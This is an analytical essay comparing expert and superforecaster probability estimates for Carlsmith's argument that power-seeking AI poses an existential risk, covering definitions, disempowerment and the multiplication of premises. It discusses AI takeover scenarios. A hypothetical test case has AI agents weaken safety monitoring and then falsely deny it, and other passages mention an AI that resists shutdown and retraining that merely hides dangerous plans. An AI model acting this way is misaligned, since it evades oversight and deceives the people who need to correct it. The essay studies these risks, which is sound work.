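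I expect almost any chatbot to pass that test, so the refusal is weak evidence. An AI that secretly wanted power would give the same answer, and Thorstad notes that a system with such plans would be unlikely to tell us about them. Understanding why something is wrong is also different from being unwilling to do it. Thorstad accepts this distinction in his 2024 paper, but thinks anyone who expects a superintelligent AI to ignore moral reasons has to argue for it.

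### Would the 0.1% survive agreed definitions?

Thorstad's two papers came after his review, but they fit Carlsmith's summary of it, in which Thorstad wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence.

If everyone counted any unintended power-seeking, however minor, Thorstad would find it hard to defend his 0.1% estimate, because he would have to be 99.9% sure that avoiding even trivial cases won't be much harder. His point about green tea suggests that he expects small flaws to be common, though a small flaw needn't involve power-seeking.

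If everyone agreed to count only power-seeking that would be catastrophic if it succeeded, 0.1% would be easier to defend. But his later answers should then be fairly high, because the systems would already be trying to take over, and he gave only 0.5% for Disempowerment. Either he thought even these systems would almost certainly fail, or he wasn't using such a strict definition. Both possibilities require extreme optimism about the risk itself, so his definition alone doesn't explain his low estimates.

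The arguments in Thorstad's papers don't justify a number as low as 0.1% either, because showing that a claim is unproven doesn't show that it's almost certainly false. Garfinkel made some of the same objections to instrumental convergence and gave a figure 150 times higher. A shared definition might well have moved Thorstad's figure to 1% or even 10%, though his overall estimate would still have been tiny.

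The reasons Carlsmith's summary gives for other reviewers' figures are mostly substantive too. Wallace, at 30%, doubted that people would teach AI systems their goals with anything as crude as training data. Kokotajlo, at 75%, expected alignment to be difficult. The summary gives no similar explanation for Levinstein's 65% or Tarsney's 50%, so either could reflect an unusual reading.

### A test case

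Suppose two AI agents doing routine tasks for a company take their instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denies it. The company can't tell whether the agents were just too persistent or wanted to escape the monitoring.

On Carlsmith's definition, this counts as misaligned power-seeking only if the behaviour came from a problem with the agents' objectives. If the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do, it was a failure of competence, like the employee's bad presentation. The false denial makes an innocent mistake somewhat less likely, but a confused system can also give a false account of what it did.

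The behaviour must also involve gaining or keeping power. Weakening the monitoring gives the agents more freedom from human control, much as fighting off the engineers would for the AI on the electrical grid. If an agent weakened the monitoring because it got in the way of its task, this is close to what Carlsmith predicted, even if the agent had no wider ambitions. But if the agent changed a monitoring setting as it would any other setting, with no idea that people used it to keep control, it wasn't seeking power in his sense.

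A reviewer who applied Carlsmith's definitions literally and blamed the agents' objectives would probably say yes. A single such incident would keep an APS system from being practically PS-aligned, because the standard allows no exceptions on the inputs the system receives. Garfinkel could accept the same facts and say no, because he assumed that a failure must reach a minimum level of seriousness to count. Thorstad could accept that the agents sought a little power but deny that this is much evidence about catastrophic power-seeking. Aschenbrenner might be more surprised, because he expected developers to solve basic problems like this before deploying a system.

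The company evidently found the agents attractive enough to use. But even a reviewer who thinks both agents were seeking power needn't give a high estimate for Alignment Difficulty, because the premise is about how much harder the safe version is to build. If a small change in training stops the behaviour for good, the safe version is only slightly harder to build. If training mostly teaches the agents to hide what they have done, the safe version could be much harder to build, and the unsafe version would also look more attractive.

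## What did reviewers count as high-impact damage, disempowerment and catastrophe?

The last three premises cover great damage by deployed APS systems, permanent human disempowerment and existential catastrophe. Reviewers placed the boundaries between these outcomes differently, so each reviewer's three estimates are easier to interpret together than separately.

### A trillion dollars of what?

Garfinkel gave 50% for High-Impact Failures, but he would rather have skipped the premise. He didn't know whether to picture a trillion dollars of damage from an APS system as wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic, a policy that slows economic growth or the collapse of a very valuable company. Some of these would require a much more frightening AI than others. A reviewer who pictures the financial crash should probably give a higher probability for this premise, and a lower one for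 Disempowerment, than a reviewer who pictures the pandemic.

The trillion dollars is also a total across all the systems. AI thefts costing $25 billion a year would reach it after forty years, perhaps without any single incident that people would remember as a disaster. A reviewer who took the premise to mean one enormous accident had a reason to give a lower estimate.

Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, by building a thriving economy of their own and getting to space much faster than people do. Multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves that case out. Garfinkel's figures imply a 15% chance of disempowerment if the first three premises hold (50% × 30%). If he also saw a 4% chance of disempowerment in the futures without the damage, his direct estimate would be 17% (15% + 50% × 4%).

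In the comments under Carlsmith's collection of the reviews, one reader who tried the exercise merged the last three premises, as Soares had, because splitting them up didn't help. The table also merges them for every reviewer except Anonymous 2, whose answers are too uncertain to multiply.

| Reviewer | High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment, Catastrophe | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | one figure for all three | 95% |
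| Kokotajlo | 90%, 95%, 98% | 84% |
| Wallace | 95%, 75%, none | 71%, without Catastrophe |
| Lifland | 90%, 80%, 95% | 68% |
| Nanda | 63%, 64%, 98% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 80%, 50%, 90% | 36% |
| Tarsney | 40%, 50%, 80% | 16% |
| Garfinkel | 50%, 30%, 75% | 11% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65%, 20%, 50% | 6.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10%, 90%, 70% | 6.3% |
| Thorstad | 30%, 0.5%, 98% | 0.15% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%, 40%, 95%* | *25%* |

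Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 disagree about all three premises and agree almost exactly about the product, but they are an exception. If reviewers had mostly been moving probability from one of these premises to another, high figures on one would tend to go with low figures on the next, and multiplying the premises together would cancel much of the spread. For the eight reviewers who gave a clear figure for every premise, leaving out Thorstad, the variance of the product (in logarithms) is nearly a fifth larger than the sum of the three premises' variances. General optimism or pessimism could be hiding some movement of probability between premises, but such movement clearly isn't the main reason these eight differ.

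### When have people lost power?

Garfinkel thought the phrase "permanent disempowerment of ~all of humanity" needed clarifying more than anything else in the report, since it was the main thing Carlsmith was trying to predict. He thought the phrase obviously covered AI systems killing everyone, or an AI government imprisoning or persecuting people and ignoring what they want. Carlsmith replied that he mostly imagined something close to those cases. He also counted cases in which humans aren't persecuted but lack the resources to pursue their aims, especially on the cosmic scale he thought would otherwise have been possible.

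Garfinkel then asked about Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulated human minds, or "ems", come to run the world. He could see a case for and against calling this disempowerment. Carlsmith said it depended on whether ems are human, and he tended to think that a literal emulation of a human is. If ems aren't human, he said, it depends on how far people intended the change. Ems might gain all the power through a series of trades that each benefited both sides, even though most people, on reflection, wouldn't have wanted the result. Carlsmith called that "kind of an edge case" for his definitions and said it could matter in practice.

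Garfinkel's other hard case is a benign dictator, an AI that acts as if it cares about human welfare and inequality but won't let anyone switch it off. Garfinkel wasn't sure this would count as disempowering humanity if the average person were as free as the average person is today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wouldn't, provided that people could still direct "tons of resources" as they wished.

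That answer is slightly at odds with another of his replies, in which he described the bad outcome as one where humans have very little influence over the future, weighted by resources, compared with what they could have had. Suppose the dictator lets people run the Earth as they like and keeps the rest of the galaxy. People would have plenty of resources by today's standards, but only a tiny share of what they could have had. Whether a reviewer counted them as disempowered would depend on whether the reviewer judged by their freedom or by their share of resources.

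The choice might not change the overall estimate. If both reviewers think a free and comfortable Earth is not a catastrophe, the one who calls it disempowerment will give a higher figure for that premise and a lower one for Catastrophe. But if that reviewer also considers losing the galaxy a catastrophe, their total will be higher.

Garfinkel also wondered how quickly disempowerment would happen. Power-seeking systems might take one "unit" of human agency this year and another the next, or a single disaster might disempower people all at once. Carlsmith put most weight on two possibilities. In one, some AI systems gain an advantage decisive enough to take nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a short period, say less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion. He thought people might also lose power more slowly, but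 he was more hopeful that they would notice this and work together to prevent it.

Others find the slow version quite frightening. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a phase in which people must keep effective control of the future while AI outperforms them by a growing margin in essentially every domain. A reviewer with this in mind in 2021 would have had reason to doubt that a lack of sudden disasters meant safety.

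It isn't clear how much of a slow handover Carlsmith's premise covers. He required disempowerment to result from misaligned power-seeking, and Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people would simply give AI systems power. A handover could count if the systems had manoeuvred people into it, but not if people had freely given power to systems that never sought it, even if they regretted it later. Levinstein gave 50% for Disempowerment, and Carlsmith's summary doesn't record which of these cases that includes.

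### Aschenbrenner's two figures

Aschenbrenner's 20% for Disempowerment mostly covers catastrophic cases, so a wider definition would change both that figure and the 50% he gave for Catastrophe on his form. On his figures, 20 of every 100 futures in which the first four premises hold contain the kind of disempowerment he was counting, and 10 of those 20 are existential catastrophes. If he also counted another 20 futures in which a subtly misaligned AI takes over and things go fairly well, as with his example of an AI that maximises GDP and neglects opera, his figure for Disempowerment would rise to 40% and his figure for Catastrophe would fall to 25% (10 of 40). The product of the two figures is 10% either way.

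In that version, he agrees with Carlsmith exactly about Disempowerment, and they disagree only about Catastrophe. In his real answers, the disagreement is split almost evenly between Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Moving the boundary therefore changes where they seem to disagree, but their products still differ by a factor of 3.8. If two of the extra futures were also catastrophes, however, his product would be 12%.

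If Aschenbrenner had counted only existential catastrophes under Disempowerment, his figure for Catastrophe should have been close to 100%, and his overall estimate would have been about 1% instead of the 0.5% he gave. He may have discounted the milder outcomes twice. More likely, he used "catastrophic" for takeovers by seriously misaligned systems and then allowed for the chance that even those would turn out acceptably. He gave a separate reason for halving the figure, that an AI might have good values. Even if he discounted twice, that would explain only a factor of 2 out of the 3.8.

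If we replace both figures with Carlsmith's, Aschenbrenner's overall estimate rises from 0.5% to about 2%:

25% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 2.0%

The rest of the gap between this and Carlsmith's 5% comes from Timelines, the only other premise on which they gave different figures.

### Could people put things right?

Aschenbrenner gave the 20% estimate mainly because he expected people to correct the failures. He saw society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep one another in check. He wrote that China is a very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military, and that Amazon has enormous power but doesn't share humanity's overall goals. Yet other countries, competitors and laws restrain them, and he expected similar forces to restrain AI.

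In reply, Carlsmith imagined a world of very powerful systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. No system can defeat the others, but humans can no longer compete with any of them, so competition among the systems does not protect people.

Carlsmith saw two ways they might. They could build aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would be excellent but might be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, control of computing power and existing armies. He thought the second way was mostly "a temporary fix if it works at all", because the misaligned systems would keep improving. He suspected that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed most on this point.

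Aschenbrenner was much more confident about controlling computing power. He suggested that if a rogue system started causing serious damage, the US Navy could stop chip shipments and missiles could destroy the data centres. Carlsmith agreed that it would help if dangerous AI needed a lot of hardware. But training takes the most computing power, so a finished system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's computers. It could also buy or hack its way to more, or work from inside a company or government that nobody wanted to attack.

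Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether many systems would go wrong at once. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that American and Chinese military AIs, built to fight each other, would all fail in the same way and collaborate against people. Carlsmith wasn't assuming they would collaborate. He argued that if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, and people may not be able to trust their own side's AI to fight for them.

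Aschenbrenner also thought society was far too cautious about new technology to let this happen. During the pandemic, regulators paused a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, though he thought such trials could have made vaccines available at least six months sooner. Carlsmith found this argument somewhat helpful, but cited research that makes viruses more dangerous as a counterexample. He had noted in his report that people have held back from human cloning and cut back nuclear power after accidents. He didn't think power-seeking systems were certain to succeed.

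None of these arguments depends on the meaning of "disempowerment". Both men considered whether people could stop systems that were trying to take control, and they disagreed. Judging by the form, most of the gap between 20% and 40% reflects disagreement about the risk rather than different definitions.

The same belief lowers Aschenbrenner's figure for Catastrophe. He expected people to try very hard to stop a seriously misaligned AI and to be relaxed about a subtly misaligned one. Suppose seriously misaligned AIs make half of all takeover attempts and subtly misaligned AIs make the other half, and people stop 90% of the first kind but only 30% of the second. Out of 100 attempts, 5 by seriously misaligned AIs and 35 by subtly misaligned ones succeed, so only one successful takeover in eight is by a seriously misaligned AI. Someone who reasons this way should give a low figure for Catastrophe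 even if they define every word as Carlsmith does. Carlsmith disagreed because he thought in most cases people would badly want to stop the takeover and be unable to.

### Rows that are hard to read

Anonymous 1's 10% for High-Impact Failures and 90% for Disempowerment could come from a high threshold for damage, but an ordinary threshold could produce the same figures. For example, a reviewer might think there is a 90% chance that oversight of AI will work. If it works, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure is 1%, and people always recover. If it doesn't, the chance of such a failure is 90%, and the failure leads to disempowerment 98% of the time. These beliefs imply about 10% for High-Impact Failures and 89% for Disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage would be strong evidence that oversight had failed.

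This explanation fits Anonymous 1's optimism about early warnings ("warning shots"). The reviewer also rejected Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. The 10% therefore seems to reflect a belief rather than an interpretation of the terms. The 90% is consistent with that belief, although a high bar could also have raised it. Soares likewise thought that few systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to stop.

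Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment also mainly reflects a belief rather than a strict definition, since the summary describes him as sceptical of permanent disempowerment. A strict definition would also fit both this figure and his 98% for Catastrophe, because someone who counts only the very worst outcomes as disempowerment should be almost certain that they are catastrophes. But for the definition alone to explain the gap between his 0.5% and Carlsmith's 40%, it would have to exclude 79 out of every 80 cases that Carlsmith counted, and Carlsmith mostly had killing and imprisonment in mind already. Using Carlsmith's figures for both premises would raise Thorstad's total nearly eightyfold, to about 0.002%.

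Wallace left Catastrophe blank, and we don't know why. His other five figures multiply to 1.7%, and he gave an overall estimate of 2%, so he seems to have treated disempowerment as almost certain to be a catastrophe. If he had used Aschenbrenner's 50% for Catastrophe, the product would have been about 0.9%.

Anonymous 2's answers are the hardest to interpret. Taken literally, "far below 0.1%" for Catastrophe means that if nearly everyone permanently lost power to AI, the chance that this was an existential catastrophe would be far less than one in a thousand. The reviewer more likely gave the probability of the whole sequence of events, or of catastrophe happening at all, instead of a conditional probability, though somebody could believe the literal answer. Carlsmith's spreadsheet marks the entry as a possible misinterpretation.

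We can't settle this by arithmetic. Even if we treat the missing Alignment Difficulty figure as 100%, the reviewer's answers multiply to less than 0.0005%, which is consistent with their overall estimate of below 0.001%. If we use Carlsmith's 95% for Catastrophe instead, the product could be anything up to about 0.5%. That is also consistent with the overall estimate, because the reviewer put Disempowerment "far below" 1% without saying how far.

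The Timelines entry may mean 99% or 0.99%, which adds another factor of 100 to the uncertainty. If Anonymous 2 meant about 1%, the upper limit falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. The reviewer may well have been very optimistic, but this row is too ambiguous to show which premise the optimism came from.

### Differences in values

The catastrophe premise differs from the others because people could agree on every fact and definition and still give different answers. To apply Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe, which he based on one by the philosopher Toby Ord, a reviewer has to decide which futures are valuable.

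Suppose Priya and Tom agree that if AI permanently disempowered humanity, there would be a 50% chance of a universe full of machines that feel nothing and maximize clicks, and a 50% chance of one full of happy, intelligent AIs in which humans have no say. Priya cares equally about all conscious beings and thinks the second future is about as good as any that humans would have built. Tom thinks most of the value of the future depends on people governing themselves. Priya therefore puts the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 50% and Tom puts it at 100%, even though they make the same forecast and neither has misread the question.

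Carlsmith also left some room for different readings. He told readers they could substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe, and he pointed out in a footnote that Ord's is ambiguous, though he didn't try to resolve the ambiguity. An AI takeover might destroy very little if the definition refers to the best future still possible, because the AI could always choose to create a wonderful world. But if it refers to how good we should expect the future to be, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe.

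Tarsney's 80% seems to be based at least partly on ethics. He found it plausible that in some of these futures humans should have given the AI systems power but didn't. Garfinkel, at 75%, similarly raised the possibility that people might enslave AI systems, create ones that suffer, or allow far fewer of them to exist than would be ideal. If people would never give up control voluntarily, losing it by accident could be morally better than keeping it.

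Carlsmith thought sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern and might eventually have just claims to political rights. He thought sharing power with them could be the right path, but he wanted people to choose it knowingly, not have it forced on them. Mowshowitz similarly grants that a future run by AI needn't mean doom, but thinks a good outcome looks especially unlikely if people lose control unintentionally.

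Aschenbrenner's values and forecasts are hard to separate. He suggested that a smarter AI would be more likely than we are to know what is right, since even a "dumb" process like evolution had given humans a sophisticated morality. He thought an AI that maximised GDP might do better than present-day society, which he feared would stay "sedentary and decadent" on one planet. He also thought the typical AI takeover would be more like a win for a political party you dislike than a win for the Nazis.

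Carlsmith replied that the right values for us to pursue are closely tied to what we happen to care about, so he didn't expect greater intelligence to lead an AI to them. He asked Aschenbrenner to predict whether a system trained to maximise clicks would end up with anything like human morality. He then asked whether, if it didn't, Aschenbrenner would be neutral between its values and his own. If so, Carlsmith suspected they had a deeper disagreement about the nature of ethics, which no forecast of the AI's behaviour could resolve.

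Differences in values probably explain only a small part of the spread among these reviewers. Leaving out Anonymous 2, the figures for Catastrophe run from 50% to 98%, so even if values accounted for all of that variation, they would change an overall estimate by a factor of about 2 at most. Including the superforecasters who later answered the same questions would widen the range a little, since their median was 40%. If Tarsney had answered 95% instead of 80%, his overall estimate would have risen only from 3.5% to 4.2%.

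## Were the highest and lowest overall estimates answers to the same question?

The overall estimates that people usually quote from these reviews don't all measure the same thing. The overall question in *Alignment report reviewer questions* covers only scenarios in which all six premises hold, but Carlsmith's published table lists the answers under "~p(doom by 2070)", with a warning that they need not follow from the premises. "Doom" is slang for existential catastrophe, and a reader could easily take the column to cover any disaster involving AI.

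One person can give several honest answers to a question that loose. Say Omar sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which all six premises are true. He adds 3% for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe even though one premise is false, perhaps because a lab built it out of curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive. He adds another 4% for people who use obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. His answer is 10% if he follows the form's wording, 13% if he counts any catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, and 17% if he counts any catastrophe involving AI.

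For nine of the twelve reviewers, the overall estimate is within a percentage point of the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Anonymous 2's answers are too ambiguous to check. The estimates from Soares and Kokotajlo, the two highest, differ from the product by more than a point.

| Reviewer | Six premises multiplied | Stated overall estimate | What the stated estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
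| Soares | 69% | above 77% | Three premises, plus an allowance for other routes |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | His premises, adjusted upwards |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% | The six premises only; he gave 35–40% for any catastrophe brought about by AI |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% | The product, though he would have guessed a couple of percent |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | The product |

### Soares's two answers

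*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives Soares's figures for the three-premise version of the argument, which leaves out Incentives and merges the last three premises into one. His figures (85%, 95% and 95%) multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's figure for this version was again about 5%.

Soares thought 77% was a bit low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't fit even these three premises. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares mostly had in mind unattractive systems that people release by accident, along with weird surprises in general. His "above 77%" is therefore more comparable to Omar's 13% than to Omar's 10%.

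Later in the same comments he gave off-the-cuff probabilities for all six premises, to the nearest 5%, and they multiply to 69%. His shorter version, which left out Incentives, gave 77%. The two versions describe almost the same event, because he put Incentives at 100%. Allowing for rounding, leaving it out should have changed his answer by a point or two at most. He had guessed that the longer version would come out lower, because he distrusted long chains of multiplication.

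### What he and Carlsmith disagreed about

Soares wrote that the difference between 5% and 77% was stark enough to imply "significant object-level disagreement", meaning disagreement about AI and society themselves. His six figures show roughly where that disagreement lies.

| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith | Ratio | Share of the gap (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 85% | 65% | 1.3 | 10% |
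| Incentives | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 9% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 31% |
| High-Impact Failures | 95% | 65% | 1.5 | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 2% |
| All six | 69% | 5.1% | 13 | 100% |

On Timelines, Soares pointed out that fifteen years earlier people had explained why advanced AI was far off by naming things machines couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go. Machines had since done nearly all of them. Carlsmith replied that neuroscientists have made impressive progress for more than fifty years but could plausibly still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain. Timelines makes up only a tenth of the gap, but it matters more to Soares than that suggests, because most of his hope of survival came from the chance of having more time than he expected. He would have given much better odds of survival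 if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

They also disagreed about how competently people would behave. Soares expected everyone to fumble through the final years, which he thought would be more like *Catch-22* than *Saving Private Ryan*. In one of his examples, an AI draws up plans to kill everybody, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this only hides the problem. Carlsmith thought the head of an AI company who saw such plans would react much more strongly, but he was less sure about subtler signs. He also expected people to have years of practice on systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, whereas Soares expected a scramble between the first dangerous system and the first reckless deployment.

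Soares and Carlsmith also differed on how much governments would respond to warning signs. Soares called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and bet that governments wouldn't even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought the strong public reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were evidence against Soares's view. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could readily imagine research bans, and countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change things, but he didn't expect it to happen, because few systems would be able to do that much harm without being able to do more. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this, and was already considering whether his figure for Disempowerment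 should reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control.

Carlsmith guessed that his overall estimate differed from Soares's because he put more weight on the optimistic possibility for many separate variables. He therefore had real doubts about several premises that Soares thought more than 90% likely, and he wrote that "this adds up".

Definitions may also account for some of the gap, as Soares acknowledged. His concept of a worrying AI was looser than Carlsmith's in that it didn't require strategic awareness, but much stricter in that it covered only systems that can reason well enough to, for example, design microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Carlsmith noted that 85% by 2070 was a bold forecast for such a system, and said he was open to betting on it. If Soares had used ordinary APS systems instead, his Timelines figure should have stayed the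 same or risen, and his later figures should have fallen a little. These changes would mostly offset each other in his overall estimate.

### Six steps at 80% and six at 95%

Soares's suspicion of multiplication has a name, the multi-stage fallacy. The alleged error is to split a claim into many steps, judge each one too cautiously, and multiply the results into an answer that is far too low. Small differences add up quickly:

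0.80⁶ = 26%

0.95⁶ = 74%

Assigning each of six premises 95% instead of 80% nearly triples the overall estimate. Soares argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% on every step. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected the number of steps more than the evidence.

An estimate can also go wrong by ignoring what the earlier premises imply. For example, there might be an even chance that the world will be careless or careful about AI, with each of six steps towards disaster having a 95% chance of happening in the careless world and a 40% chance in the careful one. The first step is then 67.5% likely, and using that figure for all six gives a total of 9%. But each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the probability of the next step should rise,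 reaching 94% by the sixth, which makes the correct total 37%.

Lifland had a related complaint about Carlsmith's framing. He drew a comparison with strategy board games, in which players often aim for a "win condition", a position from which they feel confident of winning. For AI, that would be a stable situation in which nobody is going to release a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to ask how likely a particular system, or set of systems, is to take over, which makes it easy to underestimate how many developers there are. If 20 companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. Lifland also thought that reaching safety might be hard enough to justify very high probabilities of failure, which people avoid because such estimates feel overconfident.

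Carlsmith agreed that his report could have emphasized more the need for a situation in which nobody releases such a system. But he thought a broader sense of "win conditions" would include too much else, including human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland didn't use the complaint to raise his overall estimate above the product of his premise probabilities. If it affected his numbers, it did so through those probabilities, which included 90% for High-Impact Failures and 80% for Disempowerment.

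Kokotajlo raised his overall estimate from 44%, the product of his premise probabilities, to 65%. In a comment under the reviews that Carlsmith published, he called his real view only "somewhat more pessimistic" than the product, but the increase is large. To reach 65% while keeping his 77% for Timelines, he would have had to average about 97% on the other five premises, and he had given Alignment Difficulty 75%. Carlsmith's summary of Kokotajlo's review also lists an argument for deferring at least minimally to pessimists, but giving a tenth of the weight to somebody who was 95% sure of catastrophe would have raised his 44% only to 49%.

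Garfinkel noticed a similar mismatch but didn't change his estimate. He was "a little surprised" when his premises multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Both he and Carlsmith were open to the idea that the structure had lowered his estimate. A surprising product can also mean that the gut feeling was wrong, which is one reason to break a problem into steps. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked its reviewers to compare the two methods, but superforecasters were asked to do so in a later survey.

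The published column therefore compares Kokotajlo's corrected estimate with Garfinkel's uncorrected one. Kokotajlo's 65% is about 160 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. Their products differ by a factor of about 110, and if Garfinkel's real hunch was a couple of percent, their direct estimates differ by a factor of only about 30.

### Does the argument need every step?

Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims do depend on many things going a certain way, such as the prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refused to multiply the probabilities in that case would badly overestimate the risk. He thought the skill lies in finding the steps an argument needs and making any common cause a separate step. He also doubted that all the premises were closely connected, since the difficulty of alignment has little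 to do with when APS systems arrive.

In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he defended the particular steps. He argued that the last three premises exclude very little, because almost any story of AI catastrophe involves great damage, disempowerment and a terrible outcome. Catastrophe could still happen if Incentives or Alignment Difficulty were false, but he didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, counting them would only double his 5%.

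In the same discussion, Gregory Lewis wrote that good forecasters often break questions down like this, although he thought the longest chain he had used had four steps. He said that people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen in geopolitics, and that going through the steps usually lowers their estimates. He added that listing several routes to disaster, each "not-too-improbable", can mislead people in the opposite direction.

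Soares's best response was to turn the argument around and suggest that survival may be what requires several things to go right, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If those have cautious-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith found the example helpful, but answered that people might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. Both were asking which conditions are necessary, and the answer depends on facts about AI as well as on how to lay out an argument.

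Carlsmith and Soares each estimated the risk with three premises and with six, which provides a small test of whether the number of premises matters. Carlsmith got about 5% both times, though he may have chosen the second set of numbers to agree with the first. Soares's estimate fell from 77% to 69%, a factor of 1.1. Neither result suggests that the number of premises explains much of the thirteenfold gap, at least for people already alert to the problem.

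### The lowest estimate

At the bottom of the range, changing the question could matter far more. Thorstad's 0.00002% is a literal answer to the question on the form. If he saw even a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe by a route outside the six premises, his answer to "p(doom by 2070)" would be about 0.01%, 500 times the number in the column.

Very low estimates are also sensitive to how well a reviewer updates between premises. Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty is compatible with a one-in-a-thousand chance that Carlsmith is right about everything, including his 40% for that premise. That chance would account for 0.04 of the 0.1 percentage points, so if Alignment Difficulty turned out to be true, there would be a 40% chance that Carlsmith was right. Disempowerment would then deserve at least 40% × 40%, or 16%, but Thorstad gave it 0.5%. Using 16% would make his overall estimate 32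 times larger, though still less than 0.001%.

Thorstad would still be extremely optimistic about the six premises after either change, and the objections he was still raising in 2026 are about AI rather than a column heading.

### The highest estimates on the same terms

If everyone's overall estimate were the product of their probabilities for the six premises, Soares's would still be the highest, at 69% instead of above 77%. It would be 64 percentage points above Carlsmith's instead of at least 72, so close to nine-tenths of the gap would remain. Kokotajlo's estimate would drop from 65% to 44%, leaving about two-thirds of his gap with Carlsmith. These reductions have little to do with how Soares or Kokotajlo understood the question. Soares had already treated strong incentives as practically certain, and both men mainly distrusted multiplying the probabilities.

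## What happened when superforecasters answered the same questions?

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, mostly about political and economic events no more than a couple of years away. In September 2022, twenty-one of them answered Carlsmith's questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, started the project. Open Philanthropy took over when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed, and recommended a $231,000 contract.

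The superforecasters first filled in nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers, each working alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could update theirs one last time in May 2023. The table gives the median answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
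|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

These forecasts belong to their time. The first set predates ChatGPT, and the last round came about two months after the release of GPT-4.

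By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Including the fifth premise gives about a 0.5% chance of permanent human disempowerment, compared with 5.4% from Carlsmith's figures. The main disagreement was therefore about whether people would recover from such a disaster.

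### What discussion changed

The superforecasters' median moved further from Carlsmith's figure between the two rounds on all six premises. If they had mostly been misreading his terms, and discussion had cleared this up, we might have expected at least some of the medians to move towards his figures. This is only mild evidence against misreading, since people who understand a premise can still reject it.

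The superforecasters' stated overall estimate rose from 0.3% in the first round to 1% in the second, even though the product of the six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The mismatch may be partly arithmetic, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products. Suppose three people answer two questions with 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and the two medians multiply to 25%. But each person's own answers multiply to 9%, 9% and 25%, and the median of those products is 9%.

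We can't tell from the final figures whether the forecasters moved closer together, because a median can move a long way while the highest and lowest estimates stay the same. The group had also gained new members.

Even if the spread had narrowed, agreement about what the questions meant might not have been the reason. Suppose a forecaster raised her estimate for Disempowerment from 1% to 10% after reading a teammate's comment. She might have realized that the question assumes a trillion dollars of damage has already happened, which would correct her interpretation. She might have learned how many computers criminals already control, which would change her beliefs about the world. Or she might have felt uncomfortable being so far from everyone else. To tell whether her interpretation had changed, we would need to know what she thought the question meant before and after reading the comment.

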